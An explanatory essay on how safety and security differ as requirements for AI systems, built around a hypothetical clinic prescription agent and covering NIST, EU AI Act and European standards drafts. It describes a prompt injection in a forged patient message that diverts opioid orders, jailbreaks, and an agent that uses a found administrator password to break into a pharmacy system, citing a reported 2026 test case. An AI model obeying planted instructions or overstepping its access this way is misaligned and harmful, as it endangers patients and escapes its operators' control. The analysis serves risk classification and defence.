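# Safety and Security as Separate Requirements in AI Development

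## What do safety and security mean for an AI system?

Developers, customers and regulators want AI systems to be both safe and secure. A safe system does not cause unacceptable harm to people, property or the environment, and a secure system withstands deliberate attack. In everyday English, people often use the two words almost interchangeably, and German has a single word, *Sicherheit*, for both. Engineers distinguish them because accidents and attacks require different analysis, and because a system can have one property without the other.

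A hypothetical clinic runs an AI agent, a language model connected to software tools so that it can act as well as write. The agent has login credentials for the clinic's medical record system and a pharmacy's ordering system. When it reads a message from a patient whose tablets are running out, it finds her prescription, checks that a renewal is due and that her record shows no reason to withhold it, and places the order with the pharmacy. It sends routine orders without a clinician reading them first.

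### Safety, hazard and risk

Habli (2024), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". The definition includes the word "unacceptable" because avoiding all harm is rarely feasible. A clinic that insisted on zero wrong renewals would have to stop renewing prescriptions, which would harm patients who ran out of medicine. Risk, in the technical sense, is the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. Habli considers which risks are acceptable to be a social question that the people affected or their representatives should help to answer. The word "use" also matters because the same model carries a higher risk where nobody reviews the orders than where a pharmacist reviews every one.

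A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. The American military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, which SEBoK's *System Safety* quotes, describes it as "a real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned event" resulting in death, injury or damage. For the prescription agent, one hazard is a queued order for a drug that the patient should no longer take. The order may not cause harm, since the pharmacist or the patient might notice it. Engineers work on hazards because they can remove or contain them before anyone gets hurt.

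Writers disagree about how much counts as harm. For decades, system safety engineers have used the word to mean physical harm to people, property and the environment (Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham, *Risk of What?*, 2025). Governments and researchers now press for a wider meaning in AI, and Habli's own list includes discrimination, misinformation and loss of privacy. Fearnley and Habli argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the meaning has widened to include both milder harms and new kinds of harm. The prescription agent can injure people physically, so safety is a serious requirement for it even under the narrow meaning.

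### Security and what it protects

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) describes a security problem as having three elements: an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability. An asset is something worth protecting. The clinic's assets include the patient records, the agent's credentials and the function of issuing renewals. The model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are an asset of the company that built it, because anyone who copies them has the model. A vulnerability is a weakness that an adversary can exploit. The agent has one because its model receives the clinic's instructions and the patient's message as one stream of text, and may follow an instruction in either.

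A threat is a possible deliberate action against the system by someone with a goal and resources, such as a forged renewal request from a person who wants painkillers to resell. In *Schneider on Security*, the computer scientist Fred Schneider instead uses the word for the attackers themselves. He also advises designers to settle on the threats before designing any defence, because otherwise they may defend against the wrong adversary.

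Security specialists usually sort what an attacker can damage under three properties: confidentiality, integrity and availability.

| Property | Meaning | Attack on an AI system | Loss at the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Only authorised people can read the information | Extracting private training data from a model | A stranger reads a patient's diagnosis |
| Integrity | Nobody can alter data or behaviour without authority | Poisoning the training data so that the model misbehaves | A forged instruction changes an order |
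| Availability | The system works when its users need it | Flooding the service with requests | Patients cannot renew before a holiday |

### Accidents and opponents

Rigorous safety engineering mostly dates from after the Second World War. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, traces the branch known as system safety to the US Air Force, which lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966, with 8,547 deaths. Officials blamed most of these accidents on the pilots. Ballistic missiles had no pilots, so their accidents could not be explained that way. Within eighteen months of the 71 Atlas F missiles entering service, four blew up in their silos during tests. In one accident, the silo's elevator failed in the last five feet while lowering a fuelled missile after a drill. The designers had planned its counterweights only for raising a fuelled missile to fire it, and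 nobody had considered that the crew would have to bring one back down still full of fuel.

The older method, "fly-fix-fly", was to investigate each crash, remove its cause and fly again. This method was unsuitable for nuclear weapons, where even one accident was unacceptable. The Air Force published its first system safety specification in 1962, and MIL-STD-882 followed in 1969. Engineers now had to identify hazards during design and eliminate or control them before an accident happened.

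This work led to a distinction between a hazard and a failure. A part can fail harmlessly, and an accident can happen even when every part works as specified. Leveson's *An Introduction to System Safety*, an article for NASA's magazine *ASK*, gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. The landing-leg sensors and the software that shut down the descent engines each worked as specified, but their interaction caused the loss of the spacecraft. Leveson therefore argues that nobody can judge a valve's safety by examining the valve alone. An engineer can measure its reliability, but its safety depends on how it relates to the rest of the system, including the people who operate it.

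Nobody in these stories wanted the missile to explode, but computer security grew up around people who do want the system to fail. In the 1960s, several users began to share one computer, and one user's information could leak to another. Ware (1967), in *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems*, told a conference that the military had to anticipate deliberate attempts to penetrate such machines. His survey of weak points ranged from wiretaps on the communication lines to a programmer and an engineer conspiring to bug the computer. It also included accidents, such as crosstalk between lines and faulty circuits, so the early field did not deal only with enemies. An opponent differs from a random fault because, as Ware saw, he decides how much to spend on getting information based on its value to him.

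Three years later Ware chaired a Defense Science Board task force that made the first attempt to codify the subject. Its report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), concluded that the technology of the day could protect a closed system, in which vetted users worked at guarded consoles over protected lines, but not an open one, with unvetted users on unprotected lines. The prescription agent is much closer to the open case, because anyone who can write to the clinic can get text into the model's input.

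An opponent also studies the defence and looks for a way around it. Anderson and Needham's 1995 paper *Programming Satan's Computer* describes a fraud against one of Britain's largest banks. The bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip so that cash machines could check it while the central computer was busy. A criminal with a card-encoding machine changed the account number on his own card to someone else's, typed his own PIN and withdrew the other person's money. He didn't have to break the encryption, because the bank had failed to tie the PIN to the account.

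Such flaws can survive expert attention for a long time. Needham helped design a well-known protocol of a few messages in 1978, and a researcher found seventeen years later that a person in the middle could impersonate one of the parties. Anderson and Needham compared designing such protocols to programming a computer under the devil's control, which gives wrong answers at the worst possible moment. They contrasted this with programming "Murphy's" computer, which Bruce Schneier describes in his foreword to Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* as one with random errors and mistakes.

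Accidents and attacks call for different ways of assessing risk. Suppose three barriers stand between a fault and a disaster, and each fails once in a hundred times. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million times. American nuclear engineers have long relied on this kind of reasoning. An attacker removes the independence by working on each barrier until all three fail at once. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a failure that would occur by accident once in a million times may occur every time for an attacker who controls what triggers it. The paper concludes that estimated probabilities suit accidents, while security requires planning for the worst case.

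That contrast slightly oversimplifies safety. Leveson warns against relying on probabilities even where there is no attacker, because the calculations tend to omit design errors and bad management decisions, which have no known failure rates. The firmer difference is that an attacker, unlike an accident, adapts to an engineer's repairs.

Institutions reinforced the separation between safety and security. Qi and colleagues recount that negotiators dealt with nuclear safety and nuclear security in separate talks and treaties, and that the two areas developed different rules for sharing information. AI research funding has been split similarly. The US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems expressly excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran another programme on defences against attack.

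### Why a checksum does not stop an attacker

Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a message. Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line that may garble some of it. She also sends a checksum, a short number that she computes from the message by a public formula, here the cyclic redundancy check (CRC):

S = CRC(m)

Bob receives a message *m′*, applies the same formula and compares CRC(*m′*) with S. If the two differ, he knows something went wrong in transit. A 32-bit checksum gives excellent protection against noise because it has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a thoroughly scrambled message will match by chance about once in 4.3 billion times.

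Now suppose that Eve controls the line and wants Bob to accept her own message, *m\**. The formula is public, so she computes CRC(*m\**) and replaces both the message and the checksum. Bob's comparison succeeds every time. A longer checksum would not help, since Eve can compute it just as easily.

What Alice and Bob need is something that Eve does not have. They agree on a secret key *k*, and Alice sends a message authentication code (MAC), which depends on the key as well as on the message:

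S = MAC(m, k)

Bob recomputes the code with his copy of *k*. Eve can read the message and the code, but without the key she has no practical way to produce a valid code for *m\**. Two gaps remain. The first is that Eve can record a genuine message and send it again the next day, when its code will still be valid. At the clinic, a replayed renewal order could result in a second supply of the drug. This is one reason Anderson and Needham want every message to state explicitly whom it concerns and when it was fresh.

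The other gap is that Alice can make a mistake herself, without Eve interfering. If she writes 50 milligrams where she meant 5, the code confirms that the message came from her and that nobody changed it, even though the dose is wrong.

### One property without the other

A car may drive well in traffic and bad weather but have a wireless connection that lets an attacker disable its brakes. Lin and colleagues describe such a car as safe under normal conditions but insecure. Their opposite case is a medical AI system that is secure against data breaches but unsafe because of biases it acquired in training. Stronger encryption would not correct the wrong advice the system gives patients.

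The prescription agent can have a safety failure or a security failure. In a safety failure, a patient with diabetes might make an ordinary request for more metformin, a common diabetes drug, after a test last month showed that her kidneys now work too poorly for her to take it. The laboratory sent that result as a scanned letter, but the agent checks only the table of numerical results, so it finds nothing wrong and sends the renewal. Nobody attacked the system, and each part may have met its specification, much as the parts of the Mars Polar Lander did.

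A security failure could begin with an outsider writing to the clinic under the name of a patient who takes an opioid painkiller. His message includes a few lines that look like a notice from the clinic's staff, saying that the doctor has approved an early renewal and that the order should go to a different pharmacy. The agent follows these instructions, and the outsider collects the drug. This is a prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in content a model reads so that the model acts for the attacker instead of its user. The agent might have handled every honest request correctly until then.

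The second failure can also hurt someone, for instance if the real patient finds her renewal already gone and is left without pain relief. Qi and colleagues describe this as a causal chain from a security breach to the kind of harm that safety is meant to prevent. Not every breach causes such harm. A thief who copies the model weights has broken confidentiality, but the clinic's patients may never notice any difference.

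Safety and security can be distinguished by intent or by what needs protection. Lin and colleagues, like Habli, use intent, so unintended harm belongs to safety and malicious harm to security. For Qi and colleagues, safety means protecting the outside world from the system, and security means protecting the system from attackers. Both definitions give the same answer for the metformin renewal and for the planted instructions, but they can differ on disputed cases such as jailbreaks, in which the user gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

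## Where does the line between them fall in hard cases?

Writers on AI use at least three rules to classify a problem as safety or security: intent, the direction the harm travels, and what needs protection. All three put a biased medical model under safety and stolen model weights under security. They conflict when a user talks a chatbot into helping with a crime, or when an AI agent breaks into a computer nobody told it to enter.

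### Intent, direction and the thing protected

Lin and colleagues distinguish AI safety from AI security by intent. They define safety as a system's ability to avoid "unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments, or institutions", even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. They define security as a system's ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations, so that the system keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability. Their definition of safety includes institutions, so it is broader than the traditional concern with people, property and the environment. They also count a model with the wrong goals as a safety problem, because its designers did not intend those goals.

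The direction rule separates safety from security by where the harm starts and what it affects. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), discusses the single Chinese word that covers both ideas and credits a short version of the rule to Bloomfield and Rushby. In their version, safety concerns harm a system does to its environment, and security concerns harm the environment does to the system. Zhao warns that this is not a complete definition, since one event can involve both. For example, a cyberattack can disable a train's brakes, and the train can then injure people.

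*The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) classifies events by direction (system versus environment) and intent (malicious versus accidental), the two distinctions that give the framework its name. The paper is for people who protect critical infrastructure, where engineers from several disciplines have to agree early on which risks they are covering. Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of event, which the clinic's prescription agent can illustrate.

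| | Accidental | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| The system harms its surroundings | The agent renews metformin for a patient whose kidneys no longer tolerate it | A receptionist uses the agent to order opioids for resale |
| The surroundings harm the system | A burst pipe floods the server | An outsider plants instructions in a patient's message |

Classifying by intent and classifying by direction give the same answer for the metformin, which is a safety matter, and for the planted instructions, which are a security matter. They give different answers for the other two cases. The receptionist's order is a security problem by intent and a safety problem by direction, and the flood is the reverse. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet found inconsistencies and overlaps when they mapped the definitions used in the power grid, nuclear generation and telecommunications onto their framework, so two engineers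 could agree that a plant needs "security" but have different events in mind.

Some later writers went back to drawing the line by intent alone. In *Résilience intégrée de la sécurité et de la sûreté des systèmes*, Ruault, Kolski and colleagues (2016) adopt Piètre-Cambacédès's division, in which *sûreté* deals with accidents and *sécurité* with malice. French has two words where German and Chinese have one, but the two words still overlap in use. The same article describes the aim of accident prevention as the *sécurité* of people and goods.

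The remaining rule, here called the protection rule, classifies work by what engineers are trying to protect. Safety work protects people from the model's behaviour, and security work protects the model itself, especially its weights, from theft and tampering. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI divides its requirements this way. The rule suits a developer in which one team tests what the model does and another guards the servers. But it is hard to reconcile with Lin and colleagues' account, because they also count the model's behaviour as an asset, and an attacker can manipulate that behaviour without touching the weights.

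### Seven cases

The intent column in the table below follows Lin and colleagues' classification of each kind of problem. In the altered road sign case, someone has stuck tape on a stop sign so that a self-driving car reads it as a speed limit. The biased model misses a disease more often in patients who were rare in its training data.

| Case | By intent | By direction | By what needs protection |
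|---|---|---|---|
| Biased medical model | Safety | Safety: the system harms patients | Safety: its behaviour |
| Altered road sign that fools a car | Security | Both: the sign misleads the car, which endangers people | Safety: its behaviour |
| Jailbreak | Security | Safety: the harm falls on outsiders | Safety: its behaviour |
| Prompt injection | Security | Both: outside text redirects the agent, which harms its user or others | Safety: its behaviour |
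| Poisoned training data | Security | Both: an attacker corrupts the model, which then harms people | Security: the model |
| Stolen weights | Security | Security: an outsider takes part of the system | Security: the model |
| Agent that breaks into a system nobody told it to enter | Safety, if no person intended it | Safety for the agent's developer, security for the owner of the other system | Safety: its behaviour |

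One rule classifies a case by whether the cause is accident or malice, another by whether the harm is outward or inward, and the third by whether the problem concerns the model's behaviour or the model itself. Of the eight possible combinations, only two get the same label under all three rules. These are the biased medical model (accident, outward, behaviour), which is labelled a safety problem, and the stolen weights (malice, inward, model), which are labelled a security problem.

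With older technology, harm to the surroundings mostly came from accidents, and adversaries mostly targeted the system itself. When an Atlas missile blew up in its silo, no enemy was involved and the explosion harmed what was around it, while a spy on a shared computer in the 1960s wanted something inside the machine. Engineers rarely had to decide whether the presence of an adversary or the target of the harm made an event a matter of safety or of security. Language models more often involve both an adversary and harm to the outside world, because a person can do harm with a model's ordinary output without damaging the model or stealing anything from it.

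The protection rule makes prompt injection a safety problem, since nobody alters the weights, yet the usual defences, such as limiting what the agent's credentials allow, come from security engineering. A defender of the rule could answer that "the model itself" should include the agent's instructions and tools, which would make prompt injection a security problem. But a jailbreak also uses text to override the developer's instructions, so it would probably have to count as a security problem too, and the rule would lose much of its simplicity.

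For the road sign, the direction rule gives two answers because the event has two stages. Both answers matter, because a car maker has to stop the tape from misleading the camera system and also limit what the car does when it misreads a sign for any reason, including snow. An engineer who used only one label could easily leave out one of these jobs.

### Misuse by people

Lin and colleagues use intent to divide misuse into safety and security cases. When a patient relies on a chatbot's wrong medical advice, it is a safety case because the fault lies in the model's limitations. It is a security case when an attacker bypasses a model's filters to obtain malicious code. They call the attacker's technique prompt injection, but the attacker is the user, so it is a jailbreak in the sense used here.

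The split works well for jailbreaks of this sort, in which an adversary exploits a weakness in a safeguard. It works less well when the person has no safeguard to defeat. Suppose the forger who wants someone else's painkillers asks an ordinary writing assistant for a polite message to a clinic, requesting an early renewal and a change of pharmacy. The assistant writes it, as it would for an honest patient. His intent is malicious, so the intent rule seems to make this a security problem, and for the clinic it is one. But the assistant's developer has suffered no attack on its data, algorithms or operations, which Lin and colleagues' definition of security requires. Their definition of safety does not clearly cover the case either, because the assistant has not malfunctioned and someone intends the harm.

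"Intent" can also mean either intent to defeat a safeguard or intent to cause harm. A bored teenager who jailbreaks a chatbot to make it swear has only the first kind, while the forger intends harm but has no need to get round a safeguard. So only the teenager is an attacker if the rule uses the first meaning, and only the forger is if it uses the second.

Developers also usually cannot see a user's motive. A nurse and a poisoner might ask in identical words what dose of an opioid stops a person from breathing. Under the intent rule, a harmful answer is a safety failure if the nurse asked and a security failure if the poisoner did, but the developer has to decide how the model will respond before knowing who is asking. Lin and colleagues' own division of work on chatbots has this problem. They put avoiding "inherently harmful instructions" under safety and preventing deliberate misuse for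 malicious code under security, but a request for a computer virus fits both. They also list content filters among the safety mechanisms, although jailbreakers deliberately try to defeat them. The intent rule is therefore better for classifying incidents after an investigation than for assigning work beforehand.

Distinguishing safety from security by intent has one clear success, which is in cases of misuse. Safety engineers have long planned for people who misuse a product without meaning harm. Zhao notes that ISO 21448, a safety standard for driver assistance and automated driving, covers risk from foreseeable misuse even when no part has failed. An example is a driver who dozes off because the car keeps its lane so well. Zhao lists foreseeable misuse as a source of safety risk and misuse as a source of security risk. Intent separates the dozing driver from a person who feeds the car false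 sensor signals, whereas the protection rule puts both under safety.

A jailbreak is a safety matter by both direction and protection. That classification is reasonable, since a bomb does the same harm whether or not its maker had to trick the chatbot. But the label may lead developers to measure the risk as they would measure the risk of an accident. How often a model gives harmful help in ordinary conversations is little guide to the risk from a person who will rephrase the same request forty times until one version works.

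### An AI that behaves like an intruder

Suppose the pharmacy's ordering system rejects the prescription agent's login. The agent's task is to complete the day's renewals, so it searches the clinic's shared files, finds an old administrator password and uses it to place the orders. Nobody told it to do this. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its models had done something similar during tests, breaking into outside companies' systems.

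Judged by intent, the break-in is a safety failure, because no person meant it to happen. Lin and colleagues name hackers, criminal organisations, states and malicious insiders as adversaries, all of them human, and put misaligned goals and power-seeking behaviour under safety research. They write that the "adversary" in safety is often complexity or an incomplete understanding of how the system behaves. That describes the missed laboratory letter well enough, but it doesn't describe well an agent that looks for another way in after the first one fails.

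The main reason to treat attacks separately from accidents is that attackers adapt. If an AI agent keeps trying until it gets past each barrier, the barriers' failures can't be treated as independent, just as they couldn't be with a human burglar. Engineers need to know only whether the agent changes its approach in response to obstacles. If it does, accident statistics will understate the risk, whether or not the agent has intentions.

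One could save the intent rule by saying that the agent does have intent, which would make the break-in an attack. But Lin and colleagues define security as protecting the AI system from its adversaries, and here the adversary is the AI system itself. The nearest human parallel is the malicious insider, an employee who already has access. If developers applied this parallel consistently, much of the research on giving models the right goals would count as security research, whereas Lin and colleagues classify it as safety research.

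Under the direction rule, the break-in counts as a different kind of failure for the clinic than for the pharmacy. For the clinic, the agent is the system and the pharmacy is part of its surroundings, so the break-in is a safety failure. For the pharmacy, the agent is an outsider that used a stolen password, so the break-in is a security failure, and the pharmacy's security staff would respond much as they would to a human intruder. Both descriptions are correct because the clinic and the pharmacy draw the boundary of "the system" in different places. Anyone who applies the rule therefore has to state where that boundary lies.

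For both misuse and the password-hunting agent, whether the source of the harm adapts to the defence is a better test than motive. The jailbreaker and the agent both adapt, while the dozing driver and the missed laboratory letter do not. The test would not settle which department is responsible for each case, but engineers could use it to decide when to stop relying on estimated failure rates.

### How "safety" came to include misuse

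Much of the confusion comes from a change in usage. Lin and colleagues recount that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues (2016), was about accidents in machine learning. It covered problems such as how to stop a system from causing damaging side effects while it pursues its goal, how to let it explore safely, and how people can supervise it when they cannot check everything it does. Amodei and colleagues treated protection from malicious actors as a separate but closely related field.

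The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published in January 2025 with support from the British government, uses a wider meaning of "safety". Its definition, as quoted by Lin and colleagues, includes preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes", and the report covers cyberattacks and disinformation among the risks from malicious use. It uses "security" only for resilience to technical interference, such as a cyberattack or a leak of the model's source code. A criminal who uses a working model to write fraudulent messages is therefore a safety problem, while a thief who copies the model is a security problem. This distinction is close to the protection rule and quite far from one based on intent.

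The British government soon used the words differently. In November 2023, during the first AI Safety Summit, it had announced an AI Safety Institute to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. On 14 February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and, according to Zhao, made national security and criminal misuse central to its mission. Zhao takes the new name as evidence that the two words are not interchangeable in English. It is also evidence that their meanings are unsettled, because criminal misuse appeared under "safety" in one government-supported document and under "security" in an announcement about two weeks later.

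Fearnley and Habli examine how the use of the word "safety" has spread. They borrow the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it in 2016 to describe how the meanings of words for harm gradually widen. One of his examples is "bullying", which in the 1970s meant intentional, repeated aggression by a child against a weaker one. The word later spread "vertically" to milder acts, such as unrepeated ones, and "horizontally" to new settings, such as adult workplaces and the internet.

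To look for the same pattern in AI, Fearnley and Habli start from the traditional definition used in safety science. They choose it because many authors treat AI safety as a continuation of that tradition, industrial standards already use the definition, and practitioners broadly agree on its meaning. They then compare it with recent statements by governments, research institutes and AI researchers.

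The horizontal spread they find is mainly to systemic injustice and existential risk. Before it was renamed, the AI Safety Institute listed biased outputs, systemic discrimination and influence on democracy among the properties relevant to safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called in 2023 for a broad definition that would include accidents, misuse by bad actors, structural harm to society and poor labour practices in the AI supply chain. Other groups use "AI safety" mostly for the danger that a highly capable future system will escape human control. The vertical spread lowers the threshold for what counts as harm to health. Safety engineers traditionally counted death, injury and severe psychological damage, but some researchers now propose that safety tests also measure a chatbot's effects on users' emotional wellbeing.

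These examples show that the broad meanings are used in influential places. However, Fearnley and Habli did not count texts, so their analysis cannot show how common each meaning is or when it became common. Their result also depends on their choice of baseline. According to Lin and colleagues, "AI safety" became prominent as a concern with powerful future systems in the mid-2000s, when the phrase already referred to catastrophic harm to humanity. On that history, including existential risk in AI safety looks like creep only when compared with engineers' use of "safety" for aircraft and power stations. Fearnley and Habli partly allow for this in a footnote acknowledging that they are also comparing safety in general with AI safety in particular.

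Fearnley and Habli describe benefits and drawbacks of widening the meaning of "safety", without judging whether the change is progress. A wider meaning encourages developers to consider harms that a purely technical assessment would miss. It may also improve safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, because developers can no longer assume that everyone knows which harms they mean. But it has also caused disputes within the field. The Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained after the 2023 summit that its declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and Habli also repeat a warning about "safetywashing", in which a company presents general improvements in its model's abilities as advances in safety.

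Most of the creep they describe concerns the kinds of harm that count. It widens safety without moving its border with security, since harms such as bias and distress can arise without an attacker. Misuse adds a new kind of cause, a person who wants the harm, and such people were previously the concern of security. If a supplier told the clinic's managers that its prescription agent was "safe", they would need to know which kind of widening the word reflected. The claim might cover only wrong doses, or also unequal treatment of patients, but in either case the managers would not know whether anyone had tested the agent against forged requests.

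## How do general AI frameworks and standards state the two requirements?

The clinic's managers could ask their supplier which published framework it follows. The answer would narrow what "safe" means, since each framework has its own definitions. But some frameworks cover only safety or only security, and they classify misuse and unexpected inputs differently.

### Separate entries on NIST's list

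The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American federal agency, released its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and applies to almost any AI system. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including "safe" and "secure and resilient". The others are validity and reliability, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, privacy, and fairness.

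NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the framework, takes its definition of safety from an international vocabulary. A system is safe if, "under defined conditions", it does not cause a state that threatens human life, health, property or the environment. This is close to the traditional engineering meaning. Bias and loss of privacy have their own entries, so the definition of "safe" does not need to cover them. A system can fail the definition before anyone gets hurt, because the definition refers to a dangerous state, much like a hazard.

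Under the phrase "under defined conditions", whoever defines the conditions decides much of what counts as safe. Suppose the prescription agent's supplier assumed that all laboratory results would arrive as numbers in a table. The supplier could then call the agent safe under those conditions, even though the patient whose kidney result came as a scanned letter would still get metformin she should not take.

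NIST recommends several practices for safety:

- Developers should start considering safety during planning and design, and test systems in simulation and in the setting where people will use them.
- They should give deployers, the organisations that put a system to use, clear information on responsible use, and document risks using evidence from real incidents.
- Operators should monitor the system as it runs and be able to shut it down, modify it or intervene when it departs from its intended behaviour.
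- Risks of serious injury or death should get the most urgent attention and the most thorough process.

NIST says that systems "may be said to be secure" if they maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. The common concerns it lists are inputs designed to fool a model, poisoned training data, and theft of models or data through the interfaces people use to query the models. The chapter refers readers to NIST's existing cybersecurity guidance instead of setting out practices, as it does for safety. The list omits prompt injection, which NIST added in a 2024 supplement on generative AI.

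The same entry distinguishes security from resilience. A resilient system can return to normal operation after something unexpected goes wrong. Security includes resilience, along with ways to avoid attacks, defend against them and deal with their effects. If a burst pipe floods the clinic's server, recovery depends on resilience, so the flood falls under "secure and resilient" even though nobody attacked the server.

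Misuse mostly comes under this entry too, because NIST says that resilience encompasses "unexpected or adversarial use (or abuse or misuse) of the model or data". If a receptionist uses the agent to order opioids for resale, that is a problem of security and resilience. It also fits the definition of "safe", because the people who take the drugs could be injured.

Unexpected inputs are even harder to classify. Under "valid and reliable", NIST asks for robustness, which includes minimising harm to people when a system operates in an unexpected setting. An agent that cannot read a scanned letter might therefore lack robustness, resilience or safety. The overlap matters little if one team works through the whole list, but if the clinic gives each entry to a different department, each could reasonably assume that another is testing scanned letters.

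NIST warns that treating the characteristics one at a time will not make a system trustworthy, because improving one often weakens another. Its examples include trade-offs between interpretability and privacy, and between accuracy and interpretability, but none is between safety and security. NIST adds that analysis can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but the choice of what to give up depends on the values at stake, and organisations should be able to justify that choice openly.

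NIST is now revising its *AI RMF 1.0* (2023). In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The framework's entries on safety and security mention none of these topics, so the instruction gives NIST no reason to change those entries, though the agency may still do so.

NIST is also writing more detailed documents on security alone. It has issued a preliminary draft of a "Cyber AI Profile", which builds on both its Cybersecurity Framework and its AI framework, according to the National Law Review. In November 2026 it published a draft classification of attacks on AI agents and their remedies, open for comment until 18 December (NIST, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2026). The draft uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where earlier documents had "AI". Dickey explains in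 *AI by any other name?* that a White House order of 29 September told federal agencies to change the term but left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. The AI framework still has its old name on NIST's *Super intelligence* topic page.

NIST has brought safety and security together for incidents. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a report on a meeting of more than 400 people. The report covers cyberattacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Covering both makes sense because the staff who first notice a wrong prescription, for example, often cannot tell whether an attacker caused it.

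### Articles 9 and 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding law. Its strictest requirements for permitted systems apply to "high-risk" ones, such as AI that screens job applicants or forms part of certain regulated products. Companies that breach the article on cybersecurity can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*. Separate rules, including an EU code of practice, cover general-purpose models.

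The main safety requirement is in Article 9, which obliges the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to manage risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights". The provider must:

1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks when people use the system for its intended purpose.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge from intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse.
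3. Evaluate further risks that come to light through monitoring after the system is on the market.
4. Adopt measures against the risks from the first step.

Fundamental rights include privacy and freedom from discrimination, so Article 9 covers more than safety in the traditional sense. A prescription agent that wrongly refused renewals to one ethnic group more often than to others would pose a risk to fundamental rights even if nobody became ill.

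The fourth step refers back only to the first, which concerns intended use, while misuse appears in the second. Read literally, the provider must evaluate the risk of misuse, but the fourth step does not require the provider to address it. Recital 65, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes a process that also mitigates risks in light of foreseeable misuse. Legislators probably meant this, although a recital only helps to interpret the law and creates no duty of its own.

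Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies, and providers may achieve it with backups or fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after its release, providers must also limit the risk that biased outputs will feed back into later inputs. Cybersecurity means withstanding attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities.

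The article therefore puts much of what engineers would call safety work next to security. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues find that both robustness and cybersecurity require resilience against disruptions to a system's performance. They also identify shortcomings in the provisions and try to connect the legal terms with the terms used in machine learning research.

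For the prescription agent, the planted instructions are clearly a cybersecurity matter under Article 15. The metformin renewal falls under Article 9 as a risk to health, and arguably also under robustness, because the agent failed to handle results in two formats. The receptionist is harder to classify because she is authorised to use the agent, so she is not obviously an "unauthorised third party". Her case may depend on whether her conduct counts as foreseeable misuse.

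### What the European drafts add

The Act leaves the technical detail to standards. When a provider follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has requested and listed in its Official Journal, the authorities presume that the provider meets the corresponding legal requirement. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting separate standards for risk management and cybersecurity.

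CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), or prEN 18228, builds on established product safety methods. Providers identify hazards, estimate the probability and severity of harm, reduce the risks and judge whether what remains is acceptable. The draft requires them to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the levels. It states that reasonably foreseeable misuse "can be intentional or unintentional", so a provider could treat the receptionist's order as a foreseeable risk, whereas Zhao's division would put it under security.

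The security draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, starts from assets, vulnerabilities and threats. It groups attacks into data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs that cause mistakes, confidentiality breaches and the exploitation of model flaws. Providers need measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each kind of attack. A separate clause covers threats to generative models. Prompt injection, as the draft uses the term, includes both instructions planted in material the system reads and instructions an attacker types in directly. Many jailbreaks are direct prompt injections, so a user who gets a model to bypass its safeguards can be a security problem under this draft.

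The two drafts define risk differently. In the safety draft, risk concerns harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and the document is expressly not for managing risks that organisations face. In the security draft, a cybersecurity risk is the potential for loss or disruption to an AI system, and a note adds that threats may "cause harm to an organization". If a thief copies the prescription agent's model weights, the developer suffers a serious loss, which is covered by the security draft. The theft would count under the safety draft only if it led to harm to people.

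CEN and CENELEC connect the drafts by making the security work part of the provider's overall risk management instead of setting up a second system. The provider therefore has to work out what harm its security findings could lead to. If a security team reports that outsiders can change a prescription order, for example, someone with medical knowledge would have to determine which changes could injure a patient and how badly. This step is easy to neglect when the teams have different skills.

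Some cases still fall outside both drafts. The security draft covers only weaknesses specific to AI and leaves ordinary IT security to other standards. An old administrator password in a shared folder is an ordinary weakness, even when an AI agent finds and uses it. The safety draft considers damage to property, data or the environment only when it can affect people's health, safety or rights. If the prescription agent broke into the pharmacy's system and damaged files, but every patient got the right tablets, neither draft would clearly cover the damage. The traditional definition of safety would cover it, because that definition includes harm to property.

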